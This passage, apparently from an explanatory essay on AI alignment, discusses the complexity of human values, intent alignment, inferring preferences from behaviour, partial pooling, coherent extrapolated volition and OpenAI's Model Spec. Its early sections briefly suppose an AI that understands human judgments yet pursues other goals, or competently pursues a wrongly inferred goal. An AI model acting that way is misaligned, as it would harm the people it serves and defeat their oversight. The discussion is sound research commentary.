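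In Barnett's view, complexity of value mainly implies that an AI has to learn human values instead of having programmers write them out. He wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AIs not to understand them, though some readers thought he was.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky responded to this kind of criticism in a note added to the story of the burning building. He wrote that the story was about how much information an AI's goals have to contain, not about what a superintelligence would be unable to understand. An AI may be able to predict every human judgment and still pursue other goals.

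Both sides' main claims are compatible with the thesis as a statement about description length, because K(values) can be large even if K(values given human writing) is small. These models' success gives some support to the idea that people share most of their values, because one model can reproduce many of the moral judgments that ordinary people make. But the support is limited if most of the test questions are ones people agree on.

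Barnett and his critics also disagree about how accurate a value function has to be. Barnett thinks matching an ordinary person's moral judgment is a reasonable standard, and the one earlier essays by MIRI researchers implied. Extremal Goodhart suggests this standard may be too low for a very powerful AI. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a route through the city but end in different places. If a model learned only from judgments about cases like curing a disease, it could agree perfectly with both kinds of utilitarian without settling whether to fill the galaxy with people or leave it empty. Arbital's article makes the general point that training examples may not include the distinctions that matter most.

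That would also be a problem for ordinary people's judgments, since few people have thought about how to arrange a galaxy. A model whose judgments are as good as an average person's may therefore be good enough to help with everyday tasks but not to be given permanent control of the future. The examples that would distinguish one person's values from another's may be just as rare in its training data.

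The debate has since moved further from the complexity of value. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticised Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for offering too little evidence that advanced AI would kill everyone. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Soares, who also works at MIRI, had already said that most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. If so, most of the problem would remain even if human values were simple and everyone agreed on them.

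## One person or humanity as the target of an AI system

Developers who could make an AI pursue any goal would still have to decide whose values it should serve. They would also have to describe those values, learn them from data and justify the choice to everyone else, which are three separate problems. For example, "Do whatever Ann wants" is a short instruction, but Ben has no reason to accept it.

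If the shared part is a million bits, as in one version of the worked count, a description of one person's values is only about 0.2% shorter than one of the distribution of everyone's values. The choice of target therefore depends mostly on what developers can learn and what they can justify.

### The case for one person

An AI that serves one person doesn't need a rule for combining conflicting values, such as a vote or an average. That person can also answer the AI's questions and correct its mistakes. Humanity can't do this directly, because somebody has to decide whom to ask and what to do when the answers conflict.

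On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined *intent alignment* as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. Such an AI can still make mistakes. Suppose Ann asks for fruit and the AI buys apples because it wrongly believes she likes them. It is still trying to do what she wants, and it will buy oranges once she says she prefers them. Nobody has to write out Ann's value system in advance, so intent alignment is one of the "meta" solutions that the complexity-of-value thesis allows. But Ann can correct only the mistakes she notices, and only while she can still undo them.

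The definition also does not specify whom the AI should serve. In the interview, Christiano first spoke of what "you" want, then of what "we" want. His example of misalignment was an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes giving each person a separate simulated world that adapts to their preferences, which would serve everyone without combining their values. He assumes that researchers have already found a way to learn each person's values, and argues that such a system would be less complex overall and therefore easier to design and make safe.

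One person's values are a simpler target for a single simulated world, but running a world for everybody requires the full list of people's values, which took about 320 billion bits in the worked count. The physical computers also need protection and a way to share out resources, as Yampolskiy acknowledges.

Serving even one person can be hard. Yampolskiy quotes a volunteer project's attempt to word a wish for immortality so that nothing could go wrong. He doesn't consider the wish foolproof, even though it runs to more than 200 words and covers how fast injuries should heal, how to become younger and which standard defines a day.

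### Other people in one person's values

Yampolskiy claims that separate worlds would be better for everyone except people who want others to be worse off. But many other people would lose something too. If Ann wants to live with her real daughter, a simulated daughter would not satisfy her. Yampolskiy suggests that people could share a world by agreeing on a set of values, with the option of leaving later. Ann and her daughter would then have to combine their values, which separate worlds were supposed to make unnecessary.

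Ann's values may also refer to other people's values, so a short description of hers can depend on a much longer one. "I want my daughter to have the life she wants" adds very little to the description of Ann's values, but an AI can't act on it without learning what the daughter wants. If Ann wants the same for everyone, an AI that serves only Ann still has to learn everyone's values and find a fair way to settle conflicts between them.

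A commenter on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* argued that a much richer world could satisfy everyone who just wants a happy, normal life, but that many people also have preferences about the world at large, and these compete for resources.

### What behaviour can't reveal

An AI that focuses on one person may still be unable to work out what that person values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagined an AI that already knows what someone would do in every situation. They described the person as a goal combined with a *planner*, which turns the goal into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes.

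Suppose Ben turns down cake every day. Several combinations predict exactly this:

| What Ben wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid cake | He picks what he wants most |
| To eat cake | He picks what he wants least |
| Nothing in particular | He refuses cake automatically |

More observations don't help, because all three rows also fit any future refusal. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every goal is compatible with a person's behaviour if the planner can be anything. An AI that picks the wrong goal could do great damage by pursuing it competently.

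Choosing the explanation with the shortest description, a natural version of scientists' usual preference for simplicity, barely separates the first two rows. The second row is the first with the goal and the planner both reversed, so their descriptions have nearly the same length. The third row's description may be even shorter. Any correct explanation has to reproduce Ben's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour, and a planner that ignores goals and prints the behaviour comes very close to this limit.

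Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that the sensible explanation is longer than these rivals because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of those people has to separate what the goods were worth to them from the effect of an irrelevant number. People in different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so knowing what someone does isn't enough to determine which of their choices are mistakes.

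An AI therefore needs *normative assumptions*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption, built into the Bradley–Terry formula, is that people usually choose the option they value more. This rules out the idea that Ben wants cake. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong on its own, because people's mistakes are often systematic rather than random.

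Looking inside a person's mind might also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and bets that it beats Bob's. She may want to win his money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and his confident manner has convinced her that his hand is even better. Both calculations lead to the same bet. To tell which one she made, an observer has to know which part of her thinking represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, and that takes further assumptions.

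People often guess each other's wishes correctly, so this result doesn't show that learning values is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions. If so, those assumptions belong to the shared part, and developers need them whether their target is one person or all of humanity.

### Using other people's answers to learn about one person

Even with the right assumptions, one person supplies few answers, and those answers vary. *Partial pooling* deals with this by combining a person's own average with the group's. It is the method behind the hierarchical model described earlier, whose formula can also take this form:

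weight on the person's own average = n / (n + k).

Here n is the number of answers from that person, and k is now the within-person variance divided by the between-person variance. The group's average gets the rest of the weight. If k is 4, the person's average and the group's average get equal weight after four answers.

The table shows the average squared error for k = 4, in units of the between-person variance, assuming the group's average is known exactly and each answer varies independently.

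| Answers from Ann | Weight on her own average | Error using only the group | Error using only Ann | Error using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 80% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 36 | 90% | 1 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

After one answer from Ann, an AI that learned only from her would do much worse than one that learned only from other people. After four answers, an AI that learns from both has half the error of one that learns from either alone. Even an AI that serves only Ann should therefore learn from other people too.

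The right weight for a person's own answers depends on the question. With a single answer, the weight equals the intraclass correlation. That correlation was 0.54 to 0.59 on the controversial pairs of kidney patients, so k was below 1 and one answer from a participant should count slightly more than the group's average. For choices between chatbot responses, where personal weights did not improve predictions, k may be so large that a developer would need a great many labels from each user.

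Partial pooling makes the smallest errors on average across the population. But until it has enough data, it estimates unusual values as closer to the average than they are, as in the earlier example of Ben's weight on sparing the young.

More answers from one person are useful only if they reflect stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before fitting a model to each of them. If Ann has no view on a question, a hundred answers give a precise average of her guesses. If she consistently misunderstands the question, partial pooling can't correct the error either, because she will repeat it in every answer.

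### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for serving humanity as a whole is *coherent extrapolated volition*. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this can help Fred by giving him box B, which he would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was.

The proposal applies this idea to everyone alive. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes that agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement isn't decided by a simple majority vote.

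In an example from Arbital's article, people agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the first and leave people to choose their own toppings. The agreed result could therefore be shorter than one person's value system, which includes a taste in pizza. It could also include concerns that most people lack, such as a minority's strong opposition to cruelty to animals, if hardly anyone else cared much either way.

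Choosing one person instead of humanity would avoid only the problem of finding agreement. A commenter on the online post *Alignment* described a single-person version of the proposal, in which the AI does what its user would have wanted. The AI would still have to predict how its user's wishes would change with more knowledge and thought.

Such predictions may be easier for a population than for one person. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would support something, even if it couldn't reliably predict what any particular person would want. The advantage disappears when a group is almost evenly divided, as participants in the kidney experiments were on one pair of patients.

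Nobody knows how much people's wishes would agree after this reflection. Yudkowsky wrote that if those wishes were too chaotic to predict, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Arbital's article treats a complete lack of agreement as a sign of a badly designed procedure, since nearly everyone would presumably still want to avoid being turned into paperclips.

That reply is convincing about survival, but less so about the larger questions Carlsmith raises. If some people would want a galaxy full of happy lives and others would want it empty, an AI can't stay neutral by leaving the galaxy alone, because that would give the second group what they want.

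Yudkowsky doesn't propose this target for the first powerful AI. Arbital's article calls it too difficult for a first attempt and recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks. A later system would probably have to learn what its developers mean by terms like "know more" before it could predict what anyone would want on reflection. Intent alignment with a few people may therefore have to come first, even for developers who want to serve everybody.

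### Who should have a say

If one person controls a sufficiently powerful AI, even a small difference between that person's values and other people's could affect everyone. Yudkowsky's argument for including all of humanity is mainly about this problem. He writes that programmers are ordinary people and don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else.

He asks what advice he would give terrorists who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would want them to consult everyone, and they would want the same from him. Including everyone might also give rival groups less reason to fight over who builds the AI.

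The commenter on Arbital's article doubted that equal votes are an obvious compromise. Others could propose weighting people by their present influence, or including everyone who has ever lived. Equal votes might also provoke conflict instead of preventing it, because they would greatly reduce the power of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

Including everyone can be dangerous under some rules. In a note added to Arbital's article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one form of bargaining, in which a randomly chosen person gets complete control if no deal is reached. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Without a deal, everyone else can expect

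0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse than getting nothing, which counts as zero. The 1% could therefore demand all the world's resources in exchange for doing no harm, and the others would be better off accepting.

A selfish majority is another danger. Arbital's article suggests letting the people who contributed to the project accept or reject the result, based on what they would want after reflection. If they rejected it, the AI would work out a second result that leaves out anyone whose wishes would lead them to disregard other people if they had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. This could prevent a disaster, but it gives the contributors a power that nobody else has.

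Yudkowsky also considered giving each person what they individually want, much as Yampolskiy later proposed. He rejected it as a starting point because it would be hard to reverse. A collective process could decide to give everyone a separate world, but people in separate worlds could not revise the rules that separate them. The argument is weaker for minorities, since the collective process might never offer them separate worlds. Yudkowsky thought a selfish 80% might vote to exclude the other 20%.

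### Common rules and individual choices in current AI systems

Today's developers serve individual users within rules that apply to everyone. OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can change. A hard rule applies when a user asks for help making a bomb. The rule against abuse is a default, so the model should generally make fun of a user who asks it to.

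The model can adjust its default tone to suit the context, but it should depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only when someone explicitly asks.

The defaults resemble the group's average in partial pooling, because they guide the model until it learns what a particular user prefers. Hard rules stay the same whatever the model learns about Ann's wishes. They exist mainly to prevent serious harm, including harm a user might want to do to others.

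OpenAI writes that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It argues that if models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging a very broad range of moral questions. OpenAI still judges some of these questions when it writes the hard rules.

The company also rejects replacing the document with a short goal such as "be helpful and safe". Its reasons partly match the complexity-of-value thesis, since it argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine how to weigh values against each other. But it also wants people to be able to read and debate the rules, which would be a reason for a detailed document even if values were simple.

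OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company revised the Spec in October 2026 to help models handle situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists its five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first value the foundation, and it closely resembles intent alignment. The new version also explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what a user wants, and drops most of the detailed style rules.

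In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. People's values often conflict in those cases.

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the new version of its Model Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The article compares the update to Anthropic's approach of guiding its models with a written "constitution" of principles.

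Rules like these need revision because values change. Freedman imagines that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth summer project had built AI and given it their own values. If people had used it as widely as they use language models now, it would have held back later moral change. A system that serves one person creates a similar problem if it keeps following wishes the person has outgrown.

OpenAI has asked the public for help revising the Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to at least five requests. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The main disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

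The 80% doesn't show how well the Spec represents humanity. OpenAI chose the requests, every participant could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. The model that applied the Spec had also been trained on human preference data, which may explain part of its agreement with people. Without repeated rankings, it's impossible to tell how much of the other 20% was noise.

Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. In one conversation, a researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. Its reviewers also considered risks that rankings of single responses can't reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation.

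OpenAI focused the study on preferences that many participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It suggests that future versions might offer several sets of defaults for people with different values. For now, the company decides which public suggestions become rules, and it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.
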